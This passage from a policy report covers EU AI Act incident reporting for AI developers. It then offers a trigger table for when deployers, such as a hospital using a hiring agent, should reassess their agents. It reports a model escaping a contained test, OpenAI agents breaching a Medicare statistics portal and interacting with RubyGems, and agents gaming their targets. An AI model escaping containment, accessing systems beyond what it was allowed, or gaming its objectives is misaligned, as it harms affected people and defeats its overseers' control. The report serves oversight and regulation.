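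The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It would be odd to require developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model during testing but not to tell the regulator if they lose control.

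The definition of a serious incident is a separate problem. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that it arguably does not cover the attack, which led to none of the four listed results. The Commission's non-binding guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, October 2026), an analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Because the duty to report depends on the details of each escape, it will miss some of them.

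OpenAI did notify the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The last question is a direct check on whether incidents are correcting the developers' records.

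Reporting has been less consistent in other cases. OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident in which its models interacted with the software repository RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Fischer and Presta write that when one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. The hospital can avoid a smaller version of this problem by giving the recruitment firm the name and phone number of someone who will act on a warning.

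GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for rules on what data must be preserved by developers, independent investigations of serious enough events, and a way to share the lessons across the industry. Sharing the lessons matters most to deployers, because EU law does not require developers to share them routinely even with each other. Companies may report less candidly if they expect punishment, so GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for those that report early.

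### When to look at the scenarios again

Scheduled reassessments can miss changes to an agent that happen between reviews. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the fundamental rights impact assessment for being a periodic exercise when agents need continuous monitoring. As Uuk notes, the Commission's draft template, open for comment until 15 January 2027, is meant to help deployers prepare the assessment, but Article 27 also requires them to update it if relevant elements change during use. Deployers can put this requirement into practice by deciding in advance which events will trigger an update.

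| Trigger | First thing to do |
|---|---|
| New tool | Add its actions to the inventory, and ask how each could happen wrongly, too early or too late |
| Wider permission | Check whether staff can still stop or reverse the action |
| New model version | Run the fixed set of old cases before the switch |
| New instruction or target | Look for the easiest way to meet it that nobody would want |
| More cases, or fewer reviewers | Measure how long each approval now takes |
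| New group of people affected | Ask someone who knows their circumstances |
| Near miss or upheld complaint | Read the run record, and check whether a scenario already covers it |
| Incident at another organisation | Check whether the agent has the same permission |

Not all of these events justify a full reassessment. A new model version that gives the same results on the old cases may need only a dated note, but permission to close applications permanently calls for a new scenario even if every test goes well. The hospital's contracts require notice of changes, which should also cover new model versions.

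Near misses deserve attention because they are more common than harm. In the earlier example of a hospital with 2,000 applications a year, the agent wrongly rejects 20 applicants. The recruiter catches 18 of these rejections, and one of the other two applicants loses the chance of a job. If the hospital counts only lost chances, it may need years to notice that the agent has become worse, but it could notice within months by also counting the rejections that the recruiter catches.

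A fall in that number is harder to interpret, because the agent may be making fewer mistakes or the recruiter may have stopped reading the applications. The hospital can find out which by using the housing office's method of planting known errors among the real cases.
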